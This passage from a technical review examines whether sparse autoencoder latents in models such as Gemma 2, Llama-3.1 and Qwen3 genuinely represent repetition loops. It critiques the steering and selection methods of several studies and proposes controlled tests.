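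Combining the two criteria seems to help. Arad and colleagues took 1,000 concept-latent pairs from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and dropped latents with low output scores. The average steering score, which combines ratings for concept use, fluency and instruction following, rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The paper reports a larger, two- to threefold improvement because it compares the filtered results with the lower scores reported in the AxBench paper. The averages after filtering also cover only the concepts whose latents remained.

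The Qwen team also selects latents by activation and then tests them by steering. Its candidates are therefore stronger evidence about natural loops than latents chosen only for their steering effect.

### Would another dictionary contain the same latents?

Both searches can find only latents that the SAE has learned. Because training starts from random values, two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, cite earlier work in which the overlap between standard SAEs was sometimes as low as 30 percent.

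They argue that consistency can be improved. They measured it by pairing each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to get the best overall match between directions. The score is the average similarity of the pairs, where 1 means that all paired directions are identical up to sign. TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations scored about 0.80, which doesn't mean that 80 percent of the latents recur. In a test on artificial data with 16 known directions, TopK SAEs recovered the true dictionary with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design.

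The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions led to the same latent in the reference, with both similarities above 0.7. The table shows the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

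| Training tokens | Shared latents, ReLU | Shared latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active latents across a batch of tokens. After 25 and 50 million training tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference's, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary contains the same latents. Under the looser condition that the two matchings agree, 83 percent of the BatchTopK latents at 50 million tokens had a counterpart. Counterparts can still differ in meaning, as when the matching for the ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens paired a latent for the word "average" with a reference latent for mathematical formatting.

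The two studies don't agree on which SAE design is more reproducible. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard SAE, but in Ghosh and colleagues' results above, the ReLU SAE shares more latents with its reference than the BatchTopK SAE does. Song and colleagues varied the random starting values, while Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data. It's therefore unclear whether the GPT-2 small latents, which come from a ReLU SAE, are less likely to recur than the Qwen latents, which come from a TopK SAE.

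Neither study looked at repetition latents, but their results suggest that a claim about a numbered latent, such as "latent 14137 of layer 22 causes repetition", applies only to one dictionary. The claim that the layer contains directions that cause repetition may be more robust. Ghosh and colleagues cite work in which the latents changed between training runs but clustered in small groups of directions that recurred. A second SAE might therefore divide the same few directions among different latents.

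Researchers could check this with existing SAEs, since the Qwen models and Gemma 2 2B each have more than one dictionary per layer. If the same search on two dictionaries for the same layer returned latents with nearly parallel decoder directions, the result would depend much less on how one SAE divides the activations. Neither Yao and colleagues nor the Qwen team describes such a comparison in their accounts of the search.

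## What the latents respond to, and whether they separate word, phrase and sentence loops

A search returns only a list of latent numbers. The most direct evidence of how each latent relates to repetition is the text that activates it. Yao and colleagues describe this text only with short labels, while *Qwen-Scope* shows activations on looping text, normal text and text that the model had good reason to copy.

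### Labels about names, times and mathematics

Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking a language model to summarise what those texts have in common. The label therefore describes what activates the latent, not what happens when someone steers it.

None of the 164 latents that Yao and colleagues list has a label that mentions repetition or copying. They report that the latents found with at least two of their three question sets relate to names, time and mathematics. The table sorts the eleven latents found with all three sets into these themes.

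| Theme | Latents | Example of a label |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 13944, 16888 and 6023 in GPT-2 small; 3509 and 11892 in Gemma 2 2B | "names of characters in a narrative context" |
| Time | 12078 in GPT-2 small; 14137 in Gemma 2 2B; 1341 in Llama-3.1-8B | "dates or events when something occurred" |
| Mathematics | 1119 in Gemma 2 2B; 4975 and 4815 in Llama-3.1-8B | "mathematical symbols and structures within equations" |

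The other latents have more varied labels, including the colour red, Wi-Fi, craft beer and, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, the television series "Game of Thrones".

Yao and colleagues conclude that names are the most likely to cause repetition. To support this, they would need to compare the selected latents with the rest of the dictionary. Names, dates and numbers are common in ordinary text, so many latents probably have such labels, and a random sample might show the same three themes. The paper doesn't give the share of name latents among the latents the search didn't select.

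The labels also vary with the questions used to find the latents. In layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the word "mathematical" appears in the labels of 4 of the 14 latents found with academic questions, 2 of the 10 found with enumeration questions and 1 of the 11 found with Natural Questions. Several questions printed in the paper are about school physics, which may have helped latents for mathematical text get selected.

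Individual labels aren't always reliable. Latent 14512 in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B appears in one list as "names and achievements of athletes, particularly in rugby" and in another as "references to modal verbs and their usage in sentences". Either one label is a copying error or the same latent received two unrelated descriptions.

A latent with a label about ordinary content could cause loops in two ways. Its direction may promote certain words, as that of the "hair" latent does, or it may make the model copy its context. Latent 14137, which produced the run of "period", fits the first explanation because its output isn't an exact loop. The answer alternates between "period", "Period" and "periods", then moves on to "time", "span" and "duration", as one would expect from a direction that promotes vocabulary about time. If the latent made the model copy its context, the answer would more likely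 repeat the same words in the same order.

Alternatively, the label may be incomplete. Long loops are rare in ordinary text, so a latent that was active on both names and loops would probably get a label about names. Latent 20199 in layer 7 may be an example. Its label is "Names of places or people mentioned in a speaking context", but steering with it on the question "Can an object have a negative distance traveled? Why or why not?" produced no names. In two of three answers, the model repeated the question until the text ended. In the third, it repeated the question once and started a vague answer.

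Measuring how active these latents are on looping text would help decide between the two explanations. Yao and colleagues don't report this, so their latents are repetition latents only in the sense that steering them produced repetitive text.

### A latent for the word "repeat"

Searching for repetition latents by label can also mislead. Neuronpedia lists latent 6412 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, which one language model labelled "words related to repetition" and another labelled 'instances of the word "repeat."' The latent is active on 0.007 percent of tokens, which would be about 220 of the 3.1 million tokens in Neuronpedia's sample for this dictionary (24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens).

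The latent most raises the logits of forms of "repeat" and "repetition", followed by "offenders" and "offender", which probably appear because "repeat offender" is a set phrase. This suggests that the latent represents the word "repeat", not whether the text is repeating. It should be active in "please don't repeat this to anyone", where nothing recurs, and inactive in "He hit Jack Jack Jack".

Such a latent could still pass a search by effect. Steering with it at a high enough coefficient might make the model write "repeat repeat repeat", as with the "hair" latent. It would then have a high repeat score and a label about repetition, so it would look like a good candidate. Checking its activation on loops that don't contain the word "repeat" would reveal the mistake.

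### Activation at the start of a loop

For Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* plots a repetition latent alongside a randomly chosen one. The repetition latent rises at the start of a loop, while the random latent stays near zero in both the looping and the normal response, so not every latent rises when a text starts to loop.

During a loop, the repetition latent's activation rises quickly and then stays high, whereas the Qwen team had expected it to grow progressively. The TopK cut-off may make the rise look more abrupt than it is. This pattern suggests that the latent responds more to the presence of repetition than to the number of rounds. By contrast, the activation of Hiraoka and Inui's repetition neurons grows as the loop continues.

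It's unclear whether the rise comes shortly before or after the first repeated token. A latent that rises before the repetition might help start the loop, while one that rises afterwards can only help keep it going, or may just reflect that the text is repeating.

The same report examines this timing for a different failure, in which a model unexpectedly switches to Chinese. The team aligned the responses at the first Chinese token and averaged the value of a Chinese-language latent at each position before and after it. They used the value before the activation function, which can rise gradually even while the latent still counts as inactive. In all five models tested, the value rose over the tokens leading up to the switch and peaked at the switch. A similar analysis for loops would show whether repetition latents also rise before a loop starts.

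### The same latents are active in benign copying

The Qwen team initially assumed that endless loops and benign repetition would involve different latents, because a loop is a breakdown and benign repetition is normal behaviour. This turned out to be wrong. The latents found in endless loops were also highly active in two examples of benign repetition from Qwen3-8B:

- A user asked whether the statement "People use time to buy money" is true and told the model to repeat the entire request first. The model did so.
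- In a multiple-choice question about historical eras, the model restated the answer options and commented on them one by one.

The model copied each passage once, so neither response is a loop. In the second example, it also added new text after each option. The latents therefore seem to respond to copying earlier text, whether or not the copying turns into a loop, so "copying latent" might be a better name for them.

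The latents are a poor way to detect loops because they also activate when the model quotes text. A monitor that stopped generation whenever they became active would interrupt quotations too. The Qwen team decided against training the model to keep these latents inactive because that could have damaged its ability to repeat text when a task requires it.

Latents may still activate more strongly or for longer in loops than in benign copying. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't compare average activations in the two cases. Some latents may also be specific to loops but have ranked too low in the search. A latent for copying in general would also do well on the search's same-token comparison. To filter out such latents, researchers could run that comparison on text that a model copied on request, comparing each token in the request with the same token in the copy, and remove every latent whose activation rises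 in the copy. Any latents left would be candidates for a signal specific to loops.

### Cues that can pass for repetition

A latent may also respond to a simpler cue that tends to occur with the property of interest. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this for latents that appear to represent reasoning. They ranked latents by how much their activation differed between texts containing step-by-step reasoning and ordinary text, and kept the top 100 for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

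The researchers then found the tokens that activated each latent most and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, this made 45 to 90 percent of the latents more active, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations in the paper's main results, 23 to 66 percent of latents showed a large effect, an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

For the latents that didn't respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. For each latent, the model proposed an explanation of what activated it, then wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should leave it almost inactive. The researchers tested 248 latents, and none met their criteria for a genuine reasoning latent.

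The test is strict because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a latent that responded to a mixture of cues and reasoning would fail. Perhaps few latents for any broad concept would pass. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by activation, so a model could still represent reasoning across many latents.

They also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour simple cues. Suppose the activation on a reasoning text is

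$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that is the same in every text. The vector $g$ is spread over $k-1$ other directions, differs from text to text and has a length of about one. Assume that the decoder has one latent for each of the $k$ directions, all at right angles to each other, and that there is an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$. The code that minimises the loss then shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets components smaller than this to zero.

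With $a=b=2$, $k-1=100$ and $\lambda=1$, the cue has a component of 2 and keeps an activation of 1.5. The varying part is about as large overall, but it is spread over 100 components with a typical size of 0.2, so almost all of them become zero. The SAE therefore loses most of the varying part, even though its dictionary could represent it.

Two loops about different subjects may likewise have little in common except that text recurs, so an SAE could learn a stable direction for recurrence, but it could also learn one for something else that loops share. The same-token comparison removes latents that respond only to a particular token, which was the most common problem in the reasoning study, but it doesn't rule out every other cue.

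One such cue is predictability. As a loop continues, the next token becomes almost certain. A latent that tracked this certainty would have low activation in most ordinary text, rise when a loop began and stay high, and be active when the model copied a question. This pattern would match everything in the activation plots of *Qwen-Scope*. The latent would also pass the same-token comparison, because what follows the last "crater" in a loop is much more predictable than what follows the first.

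There is some evidence against this explanation. Normal responses also contain nearly certain tokens, such as the end of a well-known name, yet the latent stayed near zero in the plotted normal response. A better test would use predictable text that doesn't repeat, such as the alphabet or a famous poem recited once. If the latent were inactive there and active in loops, predictability could not explain its activation.

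### Why a phrase detector also responds to word loops

Even if a latent does respond to repetition, it may not be specific to one level. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a loop with cycle length $n$ as a text in which, from some position $T$ onwards,

$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \ge T,$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. A run of "Jack" meets this condition for $n=1$, but also for $n=2$, $n=3$ and every other number. More generally, a loop with a period of $p$ meets the condition for every multiple of $p$. Text loops therefore have a containment problem: a one-token loop is also a loop of every longer length.

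A simple detector might be active when a token matches the one $n$ places earlier. The table shows how three versions of it would respond to three loops, assuming that no token occurs twice within the repeated unit.

| Detector | One-token loop | Three-token loop | 14-token loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token 1 place earlier | active | inactive | inactive |
| Same token 3 places earlier | active | active | inactive |
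| Same token 14 places earlier | active | inactive | active |

To show that a latent is specific to phrases, researchers have to show that it is inactive on word loops as well as on normal text. The second detector is inactive on normal text and active on three-token loops, so they might call it a phrase latent if they tested nothing else, but it is just as active on a run of "Jack". The choice of periods matters too. The third detector is inactive on the three-token loop only because 14 isn't a multiple of three, and it would be active on a seven-token loop.

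A latent may also respond to repetition at any distance. Induction heads can copy from an earlier occurrence of a token wherever it is, so a latent that gets its signal from them would be active in loops of any period. It would also be active when a model restates a question from the start of the conversation, as the Qwen latents were. Neither Yao and colleagues nor *Qwen-Scope* traces the latents back to attention heads, so the idea that they are induction latents is still a hypothesis.

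Shorter loops also complete more rounds in the same number of tokens. After 140 tokens, a one-token loop has gone through 140 rounds and a 14-token loop only 10. If a latent became more active with each round, it would appear selective for word loops even if it responded to all loops in the same way.

Neither of the two main studies sorted its latents by loop period. Yao and colleagues used their artificial loops only to choose a measure of repetition and didn't report how active their latents were on those loops. Their repeat score doesn't distinguish word, phrase and sentence loops either. *Qwen-Scope* treats endless repetition as one category.

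The steered examples hint that different latents cause different kinds of loop. Steering with latent 14137 produced something close to a word loop, while steering with latent 20199 made the model repeat a whole question, which is 14 tokens long if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. But latent 20199 can't come from the Gemma dictionary, which has only about 16,400 latents, so the two examples come from different models. The paper also shows only one question for each latent, so it's unclear whether either would produce the same kind of loop on other questions.

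### Indirect evidence for separate mechanisms

Mahaut and Franzon found that the same loop can involve different parts of a model depending on how the loop starts. They worked with the Pythia family of open models, mainly the 1.4-billion-parameter version. They cut 16,000 sentences after 50 characters and had the model continue them greedily. About 82 percent of the continuations ended in a loop.

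The researchers then created two prompts for each loop. The natural prompt was the original opening, followed by the model's own text up to the start of the loop. The copying prompt contained only the repeated passage, written twice. Both prompts led the model to generate the same repeated text, so the generated words can't explain differences inside the model.

After the natural prompts, the model was confident from the first cycle. After the copying prompts, its confidence started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. The researchers also estimated how much each attention head favoured the token that continued the loop over the most likely alternative:

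- Two heads favoured the loop after both kinds of prompt. After natural prompts, they reached their peak only at the second cycle, when the context already contained the repeated passage.
- One head in layer 8 favoured the loop only after natural prompts, and one in layer 10 did so only after copying prompts.
- After natural prompts, most heads contributed a little to the loop. After copying prompts, most contributed almost nothing, and a few increasingly favoured other tokens.

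The two conditions also differed under top-p sampling. When the prompt already contained several cycles, the model mostly kept repeating the same passage in the copying condition. In the natural condition, it often kept looping but with different text.

These results make it less likely that a single latent accounts for all loops. For instance, the head in layer 8 might write to latents that are active in natural loops but inactive when the model copies a passage it has been given. This is still a prediction, because Mahaut and Franzon studied attention heads, not SAE latents. They measured each head's contribution to the output but didn't disable any heads to see whether the loops stopped. They also chose the natural prompts because the model looped on them, which may partly explain the model's early confidence.

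The study doesn't provide evidence on whether word, phrase and sentence loops have different mechanisms, because both prompts in each pair led to the same loop with the same period. It also left out one-token loops. In the two larger models, the average cycle was about 25 tokens long, so most of the loops would count as sentence or long phrase repetition. Any difference in mechanism between these levels would be in addition to the difference found here.

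The two conditions seemed to become more similar in later cycles, when the model was highly confident in both. Comparing the first and last occurrence of a token, as the Qwen team did, measures the late stage of a loop, so it could find mainly the latents that all loops share and miss those that differ between loops at the start.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing loops at different levels. It found that digit loops occur in all types of model, while statement loops are mostly a problem of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. On its 700 test problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into digit loops in 17 percent of cases and statement loops in 45 percent, compared with 18 and 0 percent for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Statement loops tended to follow many sentences starting with words like "But" or "Wait", and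 digit loops tended to follow long calculations with repeating decimals. Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of both to attention concentrating on recent tokens. Their classifiers distinguished each type of loop from normal text with at least 99 percent accuracy, but they didn't train one to distinguish the two types from each other. Such a classifier could have learned to tell digits from words instead of short repeating units from long ones.

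### A test that would separate the levels

To find out whether latents distinguish word, phrase and sentence loops, researchers would have to vary the period and keep the tokens the same. They could choose a target token such as "crater" and place it in loops with periods of 1, 3 and 14 tokens:

- "crater crater crater"
- "the old crater the old crater"
- a 14-token sentence containing "crater", repeated

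They would also need normal text that mentions "crater" without repeating itself, a passage that the model copies on request, and predictable text that doesn't repeat. Using a few hundred target tokens would ensure that the result didn't depend on one word. They would record each latent's activation on the target token, once after the same number of rounds in every loop and once after the same number of tokens. A latent that activated more strongly on short loops in only one comparison would probably be responding to the number of rounds or to the length of the text.

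Researchers could build a first version with little work from the test set of Yao and colleagues, whose token loops have groups of one, two or five tokens. If they used the same answers and starting positions for each group size, the first token of the group would be the same in all three loops. Sizes two and five also work well together because neither is a multiple of the other. The SAEs are public, so researchers would only have to run the model on these texts and record the activations.

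Each latent could then get a selectivity score. Let $A(p)$ be its average activation on the target tokens in loops of period $p$, minus its average on the same tokens in normal text, with negative values set to zero. If $p^*$ is the period with the highest $A$, the score is

$$S = \frac{A(p^*) - \max_{q \ne p^*} A(q)}{A(p^*)}.$$

A score of 0 means the latent is equally active at another period, and a score of 1 means only one period activates it. The table gives made-up values for four latents.

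| Latent | $A(1)$ | $A(3)$ | $A(14)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in general | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Same token 3 places earlier | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Word loops | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Sentence loops | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.92 |

The second latent would have looked like a phrase latent in a test without word loops, but its score is 0. With tens of thousands of latents, some would score high by chance, so the researchers should select latents on one half of the texts and score them on the other half.

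Steering would show whether the latents also affect the kind of loop. Researchers could steer with each selected latent on prompts that don't normally cause loops and record the smallest period of any loop the model produced. If each latent mostly caused the kind of loop it is selective for, the model would probably represent word, phrase and sentence loops separately. If the period depended mainly on the prompt, a general copying signal would be the simpler explanation.

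Strong steering can cause loops whatever the latent represents, so it would be better to compare latents at the lowest coefficient where each causes loops in, say, half of the answers. The method for finding the period should also tolerate small changes. In one answer steered with latent 20199, the spelling changed from "traveled" to "travelled" partway through the loop, and a strict token comparison would have treated the two versions as different text.

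## Amplifying a latent to start a loop

If a latent takes part in looping, pushing the residual stream along its decoder direction should make the model repeat itself more. Yao and colleagues tested this on the latents they had selected in two layers each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They amplified the top 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent of these latents by influence while the models answered questions from the three question sets, and averaged the repeat score over several trials. As a control, they amplified the same number of random latents from outside the selection. The table shows the scores for enumeration questions.

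| Model and layer | Unsteered | Control latents, 100% | Selected latents, 10% | Selected latents, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

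The paper's case studies fit a score equal to one minus the ratio of distinct words to total words. If these scores use the same formula, the rise from 0.37 to 0.72 means that 100 words of text contain 28 distinct words instead of 63. On academic questions and Natural Questions, amplifying all the selected latents raised the score by between 0.24 and 0.37. The control latents raised it by at most 0.05 on every question set.

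The first 10 percent of the latents account for just over half of the total rise in every layer. If the published lists are complete, that 10 percent is about one latent.

Yao and colleagues conclude from GPT-2 small's scores, which were the highest, that the two larger models are more robust. But GPT-2 small also started highest on enumeration questions, and its score there rose by 0.35, less than the 0.40 for layer 22 of Gemma and 0.41 for layer 29 of Llama. GPT-2 small's rise was clearly larger only on Natural Questions.

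On the other two question sets, beam search alone sometimes made the models about as repetitive as amplification did. On Natural Questions, GPT-2 small scored 0.51 with beam search and 0.55 or 0.51 when all the selected latents of a layer were amplified. On academic questions, Llama scored 0.52 with beam search, compared with 0.46 and 0.45 with amplification. In such cases, amplifying a latent may only trigger behaviour the model is already close to. On enumeration questions, beam search scored well below amplification, between 0.22 and 0.46.

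### The same score selects and tests the latents

Steering the selected latents clearly makes text more repetitive. This is weaker evidence that the latents are related to natural loops, because Yao and colleagues chose them by the same measure they later used to test them. The controls came from the latents that failed the 0.4 test, so some gap between the two groups was likely before the experiment began.

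Luck alone could get many latents past the 0.4 threshold. As a made-up example, suppose steering had no effect and single answers to enumeration questions scored 0.37 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If each latent were tested on one answer, about 38 percent would pass, and their passing answers would average 0.47. On new answers, the same latents would average 0.37.

Luck can't explain a score of 0.72 averaged over several trials, but some latents may have been selected by luck. In 4 of the 18 combinations of layer and question set, the most influential 10 percent of the latents averaged only 0.36 to 0.39, below the threshold that each latent had to pass to be selected. In layer 29 of Llama, the average on Natural Questions was still 0.39 with all the latents amplified. Scores tend to drop like this when some latents were selected by luck, although a different steering coefficient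 in the two steps could have had the same effect.

Researchers could remove this bias by selecting latents with half of the questions and measuring the effect only on the other half. Yao and colleagues describe no such split, and they apparently drew the questions for both steps from the same three sets. The closest substitute is to check whether latents that passed with one question set also passed with another. In layer 9 of GPT-2 small, 3 of the 31 listed latents did. If the lists are complete, most of these latents don't reliably cause repetition on other kinds of question.

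Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether simple statistics of a latent, such as how close its direction is to those of other latents, can predict how cleanly it will steer. The study isn't about repetition. Duan used a held-out design on the same three models and a fourth, Pythia-70M. For each model, Duan measured 300 latents, trained a predictor on some of them and used it to rank the rest. Duan then tested the highest- and lowest-ranked latents on new text, restricting both groups to latents with a similar expected effect size so that one group wouldn't look cleaner just because its latents had weaker effects.

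The predictions were only partly correct. In GPT-2 small, the top-ranked latents had more consistent effects and disturbed other latents less. In Gemma and Llama, their only advantage was that they disturbed other latents less. A repetition effect might likewise shrink on new questions, or carry over to them in one model but not in another.

For a fairer comparison, the control latents also need to come from the whole dictionary before any selection, including those that happen to pass the threshold. With both changes, the experiment would give an unbiased estimate of how much the selected latents raise the repeat score, though it still wouldn't show how they raise it.

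### Two outputs, two explanations

Steering could make text repetitive by strengthening copying, which would be a repetition mechanism, or by pushing the model towards certain words, which it then repeats partly because of the self-reinforcement effect. The answers Yao and colleagues obtained with latents 14137 and 20199 point to different explanations.

Amplifying latent 14137 of Gemma 2 2B, the "durations and periods" latent, made the model repeat "period" when asked "How are physical quantities expressed in physics?" This raised the repeat score from 0.18 to 0.54.

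The question doesn't contain the word "period", so the model can't have copied its first use of the word from there. The push along the latent's direction must have made it the most likely next word. The same is true of "span", "time" and "duration" later in the answer. Most likely, the push introduced the words and copying helped to repeat them. This example is therefore poor evidence for a repetition mechanism, although the latent is one of the 11 that passed with all three question sets.

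Latent 20199, probably of GPT-2 small, made the model repeat the question that begins "Can an object have a negative distance traveled?"

A push towards certain words can't explain this so easily. Steering adds the same vector at every step, so its direct effect is to favour the same tokens each time. It could make "object" the top choice at every step, but not "Can", "an", "object" and "have" in turn. The order of the words has to come from the context, which means the model was copying.

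The latent might have strengthened this copying, or it might have damaged the model's ability to write an answer and left only copying, which small models do readily. One of the three steered answers fits the second explanation better, because the model copied the question once and then wrote a confused remark about an object in "a positive space" instead of looping.

Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often the model repeats this question without steering. The unsteered answer in the paper explains scalar and vector quantities correctly and fluently. That would be unusual for GPT-2 small, so it may be a reference answer instead of the model's own.

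For comparison, Yao and colleagues also steered an ordinary latent in the same layer, with a label about political campaigns, using the prompt "When I look at myself in the mirror, I see". All three steered answers mention a president or the presidency, and their average repeat score was only 0.16. So steering in this layer can change the subject without causing a loop. An important difference is that this prompt is an unfinished sentence, which invites a continuation, while the other is a question, which is easy to repeat.

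### Removing the push halfway

Researchers could test whether a loop depends on continued steering by switching the steering off after the model has repeated itself, say, ten times. The table gives made-up logits for the word "period" in two such cases. The best alternative token has a logit of 10 throughout, so under greedy decoding the model writes "period" whenever that word's logit is above 10. The logit of "period" is 2 without steering or earlier copies, and steering adds 9.

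| | First word, steered | After ten copies, still steered | After ten copies, steering off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying adds 3 after ten copies | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Copying adds 10 after ten copies | 11 | 21 | 12 |

If the loop stops as soon as steering ends, the steering was producing it, but if the loop continues, the copies already in the text are sustaining it. The steered text looks the same in both cases until the steering stops.

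For this test, researchers should recompute the whole text without steering before the model continues, which is the same as giving the unsteered model the repetitive text as a prompt. When a transformer writes a new token, its attention heads read stored results from all earlier tokens, so results stored during steering would still affect the model after the steering is switched off.

A loop that continues after steering stops isn't proof of a repetition mechanism, because a word introduced by steering can also keep repeating on its own. To test for such a mechanism, researchers could steer the latent in contexts that already repeat other words. After "He hit Jack Jack", a latent that strengthens copying should raise the probability of "Jack", while the "durations and periods" latent should still raise the probability of "period".

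Duan's measure of how consistent a latent's effect is could turn this into a single number. For each of $n$ contexts, let $\Delta_i$ be the list of changes that steering causes in the logits of all tokens, and let $\bar\Delta$ be the average of these lists. The score is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\cos(\Delta_i,\bar\Delta)\bigr|,$$

where the cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A latent that always raises the same words gets a score close to 1. If a latent did nothing except raise the next token of whatever loop was in the context, by the same amount and with a different token each time, the score would be $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1 for 100 contexts.

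A low score would not be enough, since a latent with erratic effects would also get one. Researchers would also have to confirm that the tokens the latent raises are the ones that continue each repetition. Duan calculated the score for 300 latents per model but didn't select them for any connection to loops. Neither Yao and colleagues nor the Qwen team describes a test of this kind or one that removes the push midway.

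### What a random direction controls for

Adding any vector to a model's activations can break the text it generates if the vector is long enough. Suppose the added vector is $r$ times as long as the activation vector and at right angles to it, as a random vector in thousands of dimensions almost is. The steered vector is then $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ times as long as the original, and the cosine between the two is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. With $r=1.2$, the vector becomes 1.56 times as long and turns by about 50 degrees. The later layers learned to process activations from ordinary text, so they may handle such a vector badly.

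Strong steering can also cause loops. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so almost any direction will happen to favour some of them slightly. Steering gives those tokens the same advantage at every step, and once one of them has appeared a few times, the self-reinforcement effect increases its advantage.

Researchers can separate the effect of a latent's direction from that of the push's size by steering in random directions with a push of the same size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for latents related to topics such as philosophy of mind. In the table, "flagged" means their loop-and-length detector classed a text as broken, and diversity is relative to unsteered text. The section on measuring repetition explains why the two measures can disagree.

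| Model and steering | Flagged, three latents | Flagged, random directions | Diversity, three latents | Diversity, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, suppressed | 4.2% | 8.5% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B, amplified, how-to prompts | 58.3% | 1.7% | 0.40 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, amplified, how-to prompts | 0% | 2.5% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, suppressed, how-to prompts | 20.8% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.90 |

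In Gemma and Llama, amplifying the latents did far more damage than pushing along random directions by a matched amount. A large random push seems to disrupt a model much less than an equally large push along a direction it uses. The Gemma comparison used only 36 texts with latents and 120 with random directions, but the difference is too large to be chance.

Steering Qwen with random directions reduced lexical diversity by about a third across 50 directions and 2,400 texts, as much as steering with a single latent at the same size. The detector also flagged 8.5 percent of the texts with random directions, compared with 4.4 percent for that latent. In this model, the latents differed from random directions in the kind of damage they caused. When three latents were suppressed together, 7 of 72 texts kept their format but contained invented codes in place of content, such as a tomato soup recipe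 at the level "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". Only 6 of the 2,400 texts with random directions met the criteria for this pattern, and most of those were false alarms.

A study that found a loss of diversity after steering a Qwen latent therefore could not show that the latent caused it without this comparison. Yao and colleagues used other latents as controls instead of random directions. Whether those controls match the size of the push depends on what their coefficient means. If, as seems more plausible, it multiplies each latent's usual activation, latents with high activations receive larger pushes, and some may have passed the search for that reason. Amplifying many latents at once also enlarges the total push. Eleven equal pushes at right angles to one another combine into one about 3.3 times as large as a single push.

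Comparing a latent with a random direction only rules out the size of the steering vector as the explanation. It doesn't show that the latent has anything to do with repetition, since a latent for an ordinary topic can also do more damage than a random direction. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified two latents by the same amount, one labeled as being about metaphysical questions and the other about humans creating art. At a coefficient of 1,000, the detector flagged 88.9 percent of the texts for the metaphysics latent and 5.6 percent for the art latent. The flagged metaphysics texts were word loops or jumbles of tokens. At a coefficient of 500, the figures were 4.2 and 0 percent.

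A search that picks latents by their effect could easily select the first as a repetition latent and leave the second as a control, even though neither label mentions repetition. The gap that Yao and colleagues found between their selected and control latents could have arisen the same way. The difference between the two latents also depends heavily on the coefficient, since at half the strength they would have looked almost equally harmless.

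Researchers can guard against this by adding a control group of equally strong, unrelated latents. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used latents that were active on how-to text but had no special link to the topics being studied. They suppressed five sets of three latents, with the same total push as their main set. The detector flagged between 8.3 and 54.2 percent of the texts, depending on the set, but none of the texts contained the invented codes. Suppressing the control sets also caused ordinary breakage, so only the codes were specific to the main set. For a repetition latent, the equivalent would be to show that it causes loops at a coefficient where equally strong unrelated latents leave the text intact.

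### Amplifying latents found in natural loops

The experiment in *Qwen-Scope* avoids the circularity. The Qwen team found latents whose activation rose in loops that Qwen3-8B had produced without steering. It then amplified them, layer by layer, on samples in which the model normally didn't loop, and the share of responses that looped endlessly went up. The team plots the rate for each layer but gives no figures in its description of the result.

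The selection method did not guarantee this outcome, because a latent that only detected repetition would also have passed the search but would have had no effect when amplified.

The Qwen team doesn't describe a control with random directions or unrelated latents for this test. It did include one in its study of unwanted switches to another language, where suppressing a latent for an irrelevant language had a negligible effect. A control matters here too because the metaphysics latent that broke almost 90 percent of texts comes from a Qwen-Scope dictionary, although for a smaller model. The team also notes that steering induces undesirable behaviours more easily than correct ones, which is why it later used steered loops as training examples. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing causal claims from the test.

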